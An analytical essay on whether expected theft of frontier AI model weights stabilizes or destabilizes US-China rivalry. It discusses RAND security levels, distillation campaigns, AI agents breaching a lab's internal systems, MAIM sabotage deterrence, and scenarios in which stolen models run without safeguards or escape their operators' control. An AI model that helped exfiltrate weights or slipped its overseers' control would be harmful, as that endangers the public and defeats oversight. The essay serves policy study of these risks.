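# Does the Expected Theft of AI Model Weights Make Great-Power Competition More or Less Stable?

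## What expected weight theft is, and what stability means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Most of its capability comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They take up terabytes of storage, but a thief can copy them like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Many people who study the rivalry between the United States and China therefore assume that the *laggard* (the state trying to catch up, currently China) will eventually steal the weights of the *leader* (the state with the more capable AI, currently the United States). *Expected theft* is the belief, shared by both states, that the laggard will probably obtain a copy, whether or not it has done so yet.

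Strategists draw opposite conclusions from the expectation that model weights will be stolen. Some argue that it makes war less likely, because if the laggard can copy whatever the leader builds, no lead lasts long and nobody needs to start a war to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. Others think it makes war more likely, since a leader that expects to lose its best model to a rival has reason to hurry, to put soldiers around its laboratories, and perhaps to use its advantage while it still has one.

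### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

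The thief also escapes supervision. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can retrain that copy until it no longer refuses any request.

The thief gets only a snapshot of one model, though. The leader keeps its chips, its staff and its next model, which may already be in training when the theft happens. Running a single copy takes little computing power, but running enough copies to staff a military or a research programme takes data centres, which the thief does not get with the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, adds that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices, and that weights alone would teach a thief little about how to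 do AI research. That is probably right, though access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

So a theft shortens the *lead*, the leader's advantage measured in months of progress, and the lead then starts to grow again as the leader trains newer models. The exception is a stolen model that can itself do AI research, because it would keep helping the thief build better models after the theft. An opinion piece on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, raises this worry. It describes unreleased internal models as the most valuable targets, partly because China could use them to build its own next generation.

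### Other ways for capability to spread

*Leakage* means any unintended flow of frontier capability to a rival, including weight theft, stolen research secrets, and unauthorized distillation.

Research secrets are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, contrast them with weights, which give a thief a working capability at once. A stolen technique gives the thief nothing to run, but it may improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned this method before it was published would have gained no model, but could have made each of its own models much more usable.

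Techniques are also harder to guard because they are recorded in code and documents and known to many people, whereas a company can lock weights on a few servers and monitor what leaves them. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an insight as important as the one behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Such leaks matter because better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

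*Distillation* means training one model on another model's outputs, which copies some of its ability without copying its weights. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015. A common use today is creating synthetic training data, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but it becomes leakage when a rival does it without permission, for example through fake accounts. The distiller sees only the model's outputs and needs continued access to the model. Outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a distillation campaign transfers, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which also cites research suggesting that the copy's safeguards may be weaker than the original's.

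Gaining access to a model without taking its weights is a lesser breach still. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating how a small group from a private online forum had reached its unreleased model Mythos through a system meant for outside vendors. Such intruders can use a model, and might distil from it, only until the company shuts them out, whereas the company cannot shut out a thief who has the weights.

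An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Because the developer intends the release, it isn't leakage, and there is no point in stealing weights that are already public. The strongest American models are closed, whereas most of the known frontier models from China are open-weight, as multipliercg observes in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, so the United States has more to lose from theft than China does.

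### Why so many people expect theft

Much of the vocabulary for discussing expected weight theft comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights. The study set out five security levels: SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

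The experts disagreed most about the top of this scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a great power that had made theft a priority. Companies do not publish their level, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the safety research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few beginning on parts of SL4. If that guess is roughly right, companies are preparing for criminals rather than for the states that the strategic argument concerns.

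Two events in 2026 strengthened the expectation of weight theft, though neither was a theft of weights. On 26 October the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies still dispute how serious the intrusion was. It is decent evidence that a young company with good agents can reach the kind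 of internal conversations in which staff share research secrets, but it did not test how secure the weights themselves would be against a state.

The other event concerned distillation. In February OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all described attempts to extract their models' abilities, and Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a memorandum of 23 April, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the White House blamed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In September the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens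 from American models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot, for instance, had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The agencies added that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker claim than government direction, and the agencies accused the firms of distillation, not weight theft. The warning still matters for expectations of theft because it describes a sustained effort by several of China's best laboratories to obtain American capability by any available means.

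As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both ended up on the open internet, whereas a spy service would keep stolen weights secret.

The lack of a publicly known case is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. The public record would look the same whether no state had tried or one had succeeded undetected. The expectation of theft is therefore an inference from states' strong motive and proven skill, and from defences that fall short of the threat.

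### Theft, its discovery and its expectation

People arguing about stolen weights often conflate three events that happen at different times. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January, the laggard copies it in March, and the leader discovers the theft in September.

The theft itself changes what the laggard can do. From March it can run the model, study it and put it to military use, even though nobody in the leader's government knows.

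When the leader discovers the theft in September, it must revise its estimate of the balance of power, perhaps sharply, and decide whether to retaliate. The discovery also changes what its public demands. This can cause a crisis within a day, even though the theft had been evening out the competition unnoticed for six months.

The expectation of theft affected both sides before January. The leader was deciding how much to spend on guarding the model and how long to test it, knowing that the model might be stolen. The laggard was choosing between training its own models, paying for spies and sabotaging the leader's project. Both sides based these choices on a forecast of theft, so they would have chosen the same way if the March theft had failed. The dispute over stability is mainly about how expected theft affects such choices.

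A little arithmetic shows how expectation differs from the event. Let *L* be the lead in months if no theft occurs, *s* the lead that remains if the laggard holds a stolen copy, and *p* the probability of theft. The expected lead is then

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If *L* is 12 months, *s* is 3 months and the chance of theft is 50% (all invented figures), the expected lead is 7.5 months. The actual lead is either 3 or 12 months, and the laggard knows which because it knows whether it has the file, but the leader may not. The calculation also overstates the thief's gain, since it treats a stolen model as being worth as much as one that the laggard could have built and can improve. Some arguments about stability depend on the expected lead and others on the leader's uncertainty about the actual lead, and they can lead to different conclusions.

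### What stability means

*Crisis stability*, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Nuclear powers owe much of their crisis stability to a *secure second strike*, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, because striking first then fails to disarm the other side. AI could instead give both sides a reason to strike first. Suppose two states in a naval standoff have each used AI to find flaws in the other's military networks. Each flaw can be exploited only until the other side repairs it, so a state that waits may lose its chance to attack.

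A competition has *arms-race stability* when nothing one side builds pushes the other to build faster or bigger. If a new American data centre leads Beijing to double its order for chips, and the doubled order leads Washington to approve two more data centres, the competition lacks arms-race stability, even if neither government is considering an attack. Rivals may race as fast as they can while neither sees any advantage in attacking first, so anyone who claims that theft makes the competition "more stable" needs to specify which kind of stability they mean.

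In a *preventive attack*, a state that faces no imminent attack strikes to stop a future shift in power. For example, a state that is behind in AI might wreck the leader's largest data centre because the model being trained there might, a year later, give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. Such attacks are usually explained by a *commitment problem*, in which a state that will become stronger cannot bind itself in advance not to use that strength. One proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), would use the threat of such attacks as deterrence, with each power expecting rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

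A state launches a *preemptive attack* out of a more immediate fear, that the enemy is about to strike. It would be preemption if the leader saw the laggard's AI agents preparing to black out its command networks within hours and disabled the servers running those agents first. Expected theft most directly affects preventive motives, because it changes what each side expects the balance of power to be in a year or two.

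Some argue that theft stabilizes the competition by keeping the rivals near *parity*, a roughly equal distribution of power, so that neither has to attack to stop the other from reaching *preponderance*, a distribution in which one side clearly dominates. Others argue that it destabilizes the competition because a leader expecting theft will race with a smaller *safety margin*, the time and effort a developer can spend on making a model safe without losing its lead. They also expect the leader to treat its laboratories and its rival increasingly as military matters. A third group thinks theft changes little because the chips, the people and the next model stay where they were.

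## The case that leakage stabilizes

The argument that leakage stabilizes the competition has four steps. First, a lead does not last if a rival can copy the leader's models. Second, a laggard that expects to catch up by copying need not risk a war to stop the leader. Third, a leader that expects its rival to copy each new model gains less by racing for dominance. Fourth, if the laggard does act against the leader, theft is cheaper than bombing data centres and less likely to start a war. No single author makes the whole argument, and those who supply the individual steps are mostly arguing for something else.

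### How long a copied lead lasts

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the first step of the argument, that espionage could make any advantage from AI short-lived, as one view among several. One of the two sources it cites for this view is an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

People who badly want to prevent theft also accept that it would let a rival catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*, that an adversary could match trillions of dollars and decades of work by stealing one file. He concludes that the United States must secure its laboratories or it will be building advanced AI for the Chinese Communist Party. But the theft would guarantee the adversary a match only on the day it happened.

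How far behind a stolen copy leaves the thief depends on the copy's age and on how fast the leader is improving. The evaluation organisation METR offers one measure of improvement, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours that skilled professionals need for it. (The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.) A commentary on METR's figures for 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, which works out at a doubling every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is *d* months and the copy is *a* months old, the leader's time horizon exceeds the thief's by a factor of

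2^(*a*/*d*).

A thief with a six-month-old copy is therefore behind by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the leader's newest model can do tasks that take a professional 32 hours, the stolen one can do tasks that take about 10 hours.

The table gives the same factor for other ages and growth rates. METR's older estimate was a doubling every 7 months. The last column is hypothetical and shows growth at twice the recent pace.

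| Age of the stolen copy | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 102 |

If the leader keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, a laggard that steals its newest model every six months would never be more than about 3.2 times behind. A laggard that steals nothing and doubles every 7 months would keep falling further behind. If the two start level, the leader would be 3 times ahead after one year, 9 times after two and 29 times after three.

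The cap depends on how often thefts succeed. If they succeed once a year, the gap reaches tenfold before the next copy arrives. A thief who normally succeeds every six months falls equally far behind after one failed attempt. If growth were twice as fast as it has been recently, a six-month-old copy would be as far behind as a year-old copy is now. A capable laggard whose own work keeps it six months behind may also gain little from stealing a nine-month-old model.

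The cap would weaken most if the leader made a single jump that the thief could not copy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, might let one state leap ahead to *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a recursion packed a year's progress into a month, a month-old copy would trail by a factor of 10 instead of 1.2. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence. That might leave time for another theft, though the leader would presumably guard that model more closely than any before it.

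Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a state could probably gain a decisive military advantage only through a sudden leap, since rivals would see a gradual advantage coming and could spy or intervene in time. If they are right, theft limits leads well when progress is gradual and the leader was unlikely to dominate anyway, but poorly when progress is sudden, which is the case that frightens people. This is the most serious weakness in the first step.

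The factors in the table also compare task lengths, which are a poor guide to military power, and METR's measurements are rough. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The 1.8-fold gap for a three-month-old copy is not much bigger than these revisions.

### Espionage or attack

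The second step of the argument comes from Katzke and Futerman, whose paper opposes an American race to superintelligence. They grant racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack American data centres and chip plants before the United States built superintelligence, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. They call this attack preemptive, though its purpose is preventive. The rival might instead steal the American project's research and model weights.

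Washington then faces a dilemma, because rivals may keep pace with the American project if espionage works, but the project may provoke an attack if espionage fails.

Katzke and Futerman present both halves of their dilemma as warnings, and they propose an agreement not to build superintelligence. Someone who thinks leakage stabilizes can accept the dilemma but treat its first half as good news, because a rival that can steal has an alternative to war. This inference goes only slightly beyond their paper. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to making the argument themselves when they write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. China has a strong programme, so its hopes depend less on theft than Russia's do.

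The laggard's confidence matters as well as its ability. Suppose the leader's dominance would cost the laggard *D*, a war that reliably prevented it would cost *W*, and theft would restore the balance with probability *p*. The laggard prefers to wait and steal when

(1 − *p*) × *D* < *W*,

which means when *p* is greater than 1 − *W*/*D*. With invented values of 100 for *D* and 80 for *W*, anything above a 20% chance of successful theft is enough to keep the peace. If war would cost only 30, the laggard needs a chance above 70%. So even a faint hope of theft can prevent a war that the laggard already finds nearly as bad as domination. And if war would be worse than domination, the laggard would not attack in any case, and theft prevents nothing.

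Analysts disagree about which of these situations the United States and China are in. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless research. They add that a government might still take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also raises the possibility that adversaries would risk nuclear escalation to avoid a threat to their sovereignty.

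A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* offers some indirect evidence. The reader cited the writer Robert Wright's argument that a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American AI, and asked whether the apparent absence of sabotage means that adversaries expect espionage to serve them better. That may be the reason, but sabotage would also appear absent if Beijing doubted that superintelligence was near, feared American retaliation, or had sabotaged American AI without anyone noticing.

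Katzke and Futerman add a caveat to their dilemma. A rival might also hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race itself. But that requires a dangerously close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety. Theft that keeps the rival close could also leave the leader without that time.

### A smaller prize for winning

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, gives the plainest version of the third step. If the loser of the race can steal the winning model, winning is worth less because the winner will not be the only state with that AI for long. Losing is also less bad, because the loser soon has the model too. Theft therefore reduces the incentive to race, which is the difference in value between winning and losing.

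For example, suppose the winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10 for each month of the winner's monopoly. The gap between winning and losing is then 240 points if the monopoly lasts 12 months, but only 60 if it lasts 3. The post adds that, conversely, better security could make states race harder, but it calls this only a plausible effect and does not claim that securing weights does more harm than good.

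Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, also doubts that securing AI laboratories is clearly good, but points to a fact that fits the third step badly. OpenAI had raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work). Even if anyone with good hackers can steal the result, investors probably paid for it because they want customers, whom a foreign government with a stolen model can't easily take away. Russia, for example, lacks the chips to compete on price, as Banerjee points out. Expected theft would then do little to slow a company that races for revenue. It should matter more to a government deciding whether to fund a crash programme for strategic dominance, which is the decision the third step is about.

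Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that parity makes racing less attractive. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched recent American reasoning models. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles back, may as well run. Two runners who are both at the starting line would do better to call off the race. Goldstein and Salib add that if advantages in AI compound, a further gain is worth most to a country that already has a comfortable lead and least when the two countries are level.

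Goldstein and Salib do not discuss theft of weights, but frequent theft would keep the rivals nearly level, where extra effort gains them little. However, the runners in their example can agree to cancel the race. If they cannot, Goldstein and Salib write, each should run as hard as possible. Parity therefore calms a race only if theft also shrinks the winner's prize or the two governments can agree to stop.

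### MAIM and its escalation ladder

The fourth step, that theft is a milder response than attack, draws on MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They start from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state either way, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone, itself included. Both dangers give other states a motive to sabotage the project.

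Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM a state would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, rather than retaliate afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. The threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They consider it credible because frontier data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury. MAIM also requires states to see what their rivals are building, which is a separate difficulty.

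Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from least to most provocative. Plain espionage is the lowest rung. Stealing weights is on the next, along with covert sabotage such as degrading a training run. The higher rungs are, in order, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the data centres, and wider hostilities.

These authors rank theft as less provocative than bombing, but they do not claim that a successful theft removes the reason to bomb. That claim comes from Katzke and Futerman, who present theft as something a rival might do instead of attacking and say it could close technological gaps "at minimal cost".

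*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed version of the proposal, does include the general idea that balance brings calm. It says the American nuclear monopoly lasted roughly four years before Soviet parity led to a tense but stable standoff. It attributes that parity to Soviet scientists and does not mention Soviet spies.

### The argument against superpower-proof security

If a laggard's ability to steal weights helps keep the peace, then very good security is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They think it implausible that a company could secure its weights against a superpower, and they warn that trying would raise the risk of escalation. They compare hardening an AI project to building missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, reasoning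 that a country able to shoot down a retaliatory strike might feel free to strike first. A state whose AI project no rival could disrupt would be in a similar position.

The comparison concerns sabotage more than theft, because MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to disruption but does not require their weights to be easy to copy. In practice, though, isolated networks, strict staff vetting and few points of access keep out both thieves and saboteurs, so a leader that leaves itself open to sabotage will usually also be open to theft. This too is an inference, and it would fail if someone found a defence that worked only against copying.

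The time hardening takes makes it even more provocative. Arnold (2025) argues for hardening in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, and warns that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. A laggard that watched the construction could estimate when theft and sabotage would both stop working, and might decide to attack before then. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardened its project and ignored demands for transparency would give other states ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

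Strong security also has drawbacks for the leader. The post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that state-proof security would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Katzke and Futerman expect that intense surveillance and air-gapping (cutting computers off from outside networks) could deter talented people from joining. They add that extreme security probably means gathering the project in a few places, where a single military attack could destroy it.

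Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more hopeful. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he agrees that a company that dramatically tightened security on its own would slow its research and products, but thinks collective investment in security research could reduce that burden. If he is right, the objection that security burdens companies too much weakens, but the objection that it risks escalation remains, because security that was effective and easy to adopt would bring forward the laggard's last chance to steal.

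These doubts about security against superpowers are not an argument for leaving weights unguarded. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep weights from terrorists, and the Center for AI Safety's summary of their paper compares the protection weights need to that given to classified intelligence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post about the paper, puts terrorist-proof security ahead of superpower-proof security. Part of the reason, Hendrycks told Lawfare, is that AI that helps make biological weapons is very risky in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower. The security that Hendrycks and colleagues want is probably around SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, well short of SL5.

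Weights that leak to one superpower may spread further. Once the laggard has a copy, terrorists have a second place to steal it from, and the leader cannot control how well the laggard guards it. Some of the model's abilities could also end up on the open internet if a state passed a stolen copy to one of the Chinese developers that publish their weights, or if such a developer distilled the model.

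### Theft as a hostile act

MAIM's escalation ladder places weight theft next to covert sabotage, which makes theft a hostile act that invites a response. This is a difficulty for anyone who argues that theft creates balance, since it seems odd to expect peace from something the theory lists as a step towards war.

Still, the same theft can anger the leader and reassure the laggard. Its effect on stability depends on whether having the model removes the laggard's reason to escalate further and whether the leader responds mildly.

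The American reaction to distillation is a small piece of evidence on the second point. On 22 July 2026, before the joint warning by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers reached through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Those economic penalties fall far short of force. But distillation takes much less than stealing a full set of weights would, and Washington might react more harshly if it considered the stolen model decisive.

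Theft is an imperfect substitute for sabotage because it leaves two states with the dangerous model instead of none. That may satisfy a laggard whose main fear is domination. Under MAIM, however, rivals also have reason to intervene because the leader might lose control of what it builds. Owning a copy doesn't protect the laggard from that, and running the copy adds a second risk of the same accident. A government that feared loss of control more than American power would still have reason to sabotage the project after stealing the weights.

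## The case that leakage destabilizes

The case that leakage destabilizes rests mostly on how the leader responds to expected theft, while the case that it stabilizes rests mostly on the laggard's option to wait and copy instead of attacking. A leader that expects theft may give up the time it had set aside for safety, or use its advantage before a thief can match it. It may also put AI development under military protection and secrecy, which alarms the rival. The stolen copy may run without safeguards and spread to others. These four mechanisms have separate premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

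### Lost time for safety

A company that is nine months ahead can spend four months making a model safe and still be first. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that theft would remove this time for safety work at the worst moment. That moment is the completion of a superhuman automated researcher, an AI that does AI research better than people do. Safety work matters most then because each model may build a more powerful one, and a stolen copy is worth most for the same reason.

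Suppose the leader finishes such a model in January, nine months before the laggard would have built its own, and pauses for four months of safety work. Without a theft, it resumes in May with a five-month lead. But if the laggard copies the model in January and doesn't pause, by May it has done four months of automated research while the leader has done none. If automated research doubled capability every 1.8 months, the laggard would be ahead by a factor of 2^(4/1.8), or about 4.7. The laggard has fewer chips, so its research would be slower, but even if capability doubled only every 3.6 months, it would be ahead by a factor of about 2.2. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a thief stays behind only while the leader keeps working, so a leader that expects theft has a reason not to pause.

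*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a similar sequence two years before Harjas. In its scenario, an American company has a model that speeds up its AI research roughly tenfold. The company wants to pause for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. While it discusses what to do, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the copy to build stronger systems in the hope of overtaking the United States. The foreign power then either loses control of those systems or uses them to attack other countries.

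In a companion scenario in the same paper, which involves no theft, the company's leaders refuse to pause because a less cautious rival might catch up, and the American government feels immense pressure to deploy AI-designed weapons that nobody fully understands. Together, the two scenarios could easily lead to a destructive arms race, since a stolen model able to automate weapons research would put both governments under that pressure at once. But Wasil and colleagues offered their scenarios as plausible cases for testing emergency plans, not as forecasts.

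Others also connect theft to haste. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make racing worse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper against sacrificing regulation to win the race, discusses the scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2. The theft eliminates whatever safety margin the leader had.

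Harjas's evidence that theft is likely consists of break-ins by security startups. For example, Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. This makes it plausible that a state could get in too, but taking over an employee's account falls short of copying the weights.

Someone who thinks leakage is stabilizing can reply that safety work takes less time than this mechanism assumes. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the effect of safety work on the race is "too small to matter". If so, even a thin lead leaves enough time for safety work. This reply is more convincing for routine testing than for the months-long pause that Wasil and colleagues describe.

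The lagging country may pause too. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE-Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. But a secret state project running a stolen model would probably not wait for the same regulators to approve it.

Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for America to let its laboratories push the frontier before they can withstand state hackers. A government that took this advice would respond to expected theft by slowing down. Whether it would slow down depends on whether it thinks the laggard could reach the frontier without stealing. Formal models can describe the trade-off between safety and speed more precisely, but they can't establish what a frightened government will believe.

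### Using the advantage before it goes

The leader may also be tempted to act while it is still ahead. It could demand, under threat, that its rival halt its AI programme or accept inspections. It could disable the rival's data centres with a cyberattack. If it discovered a theft, it could attack the thief before the copy became useful.

This mechanism requires a leading state that values its lead highly. In "The Free World Must Prevail", another part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake. A government that believed this would find it hard to accept losing that advantage.

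Let acting now be worth *A* to the leader, after subtracting the costs. Let waiting be worth *B* if the lead survives and nothing if the laggard steals it, which happens with probability *q*. The leader prefers to act now when

*A* > (1 − *q*) × *B*,

which means when *q* is greater than 1 − *A*/*B*. If *A* is 30 and *B* is 60, the leader acts once it puts the chance of theft above 50%.

A higher chance of theft gave the laggard a reason to wait, and in the earlier example with a costly war, any chance above 20% was enough. If both states put the chance at 60%, the laggard in that example waits, but the leader in this one acts. Expected theft has then shifted the motive for attack from the laggard to the leader. The leader's motive seems to me the largest omission from the stabilizing argument.

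Rendall and colleagues come close to describing this mechanism when they write that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* includes a related worry about a "digital first-strike", an incentive to deploy AI before the other side does. Wasil and colleagues list "defending forward", or disrupting the attacker's cyber operations before they succeed, as one way to prevent theft. Beijing would see this as an attack on its intelligence services, even if Washington considered it a security measure.

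The formula overstates the leader's temptation to act in one respect, because it assumes that theft would eliminate the lead. Waiting would still be worth something to the leader after a theft, so the leader must consider theft more likely than the formula implies before it prefers to act.

An attack on the thief also cannot undo the copying because, as Wasil and colleagues put it, nobody can "unrelease" weights. The leader would have to destroy the chips that run the copy and keep destroying their replacements. If the thief has nuclear weapons, the expected damage from retaliation could make *A* negative, in which case even certain theft would not justify acting. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly. This reply is strong against bombing but weaker against cyberattacks and threats, which a government might expect to use without provoking retaliation.

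### Soldiers, secrecy and the rival's reading of them

A government that fears theft will want to protect its laboratories, and its intelligence agencies and armed forces are best able to do that. American writers and officials have made this argument for several years. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the laboratories measured their security against "random tech startups" rather than important defence projects. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI.

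*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) connects that recommendation directly to espionage. It claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and gives this as a reason for the growing calls for government involvement. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes the more modest proposals that intelligence agencies give companies classified threat briefings and that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure. One concern it raises is that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American security officials do.

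The pressure continued in 2026. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In their joint warning in September, intelligence agencies called China's distillation tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

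Most of these people want intelligence agencies to help companies, but do not want the military to run them. Wasil and colleagues go further, suggesting that the government might require the most dangerous research to take place in a national laboratory, where the Defense Department and intelligence agencies could impose security clearances, isolated networks and computers cut off from the internet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats protecting weights and research secrets as a necessary step towards an American national project, but warns that racing for unilateral advantage is highly dangerous.

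A well-guarded laboratory looks much the same from outside whether its purpose is defensive or aggressive. The United States might move its best researchers to a military site, stop them from publishing and give them security clearances, all to keep thieves out. Analysts in Beijing would see a secret military programme to build the most powerful technology in the world, and they would know less about it than they knew about the company it replaced. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's measures to protect itself make another state feel less safe.

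The laggard has reason to assume the worst. Katzke and Futerman argue that American control of superintelligence would permanently undermine Chinese security. Foreign governments may fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". If Beijing responds with a secret military project of its own, American officials have a new reason for alarm.

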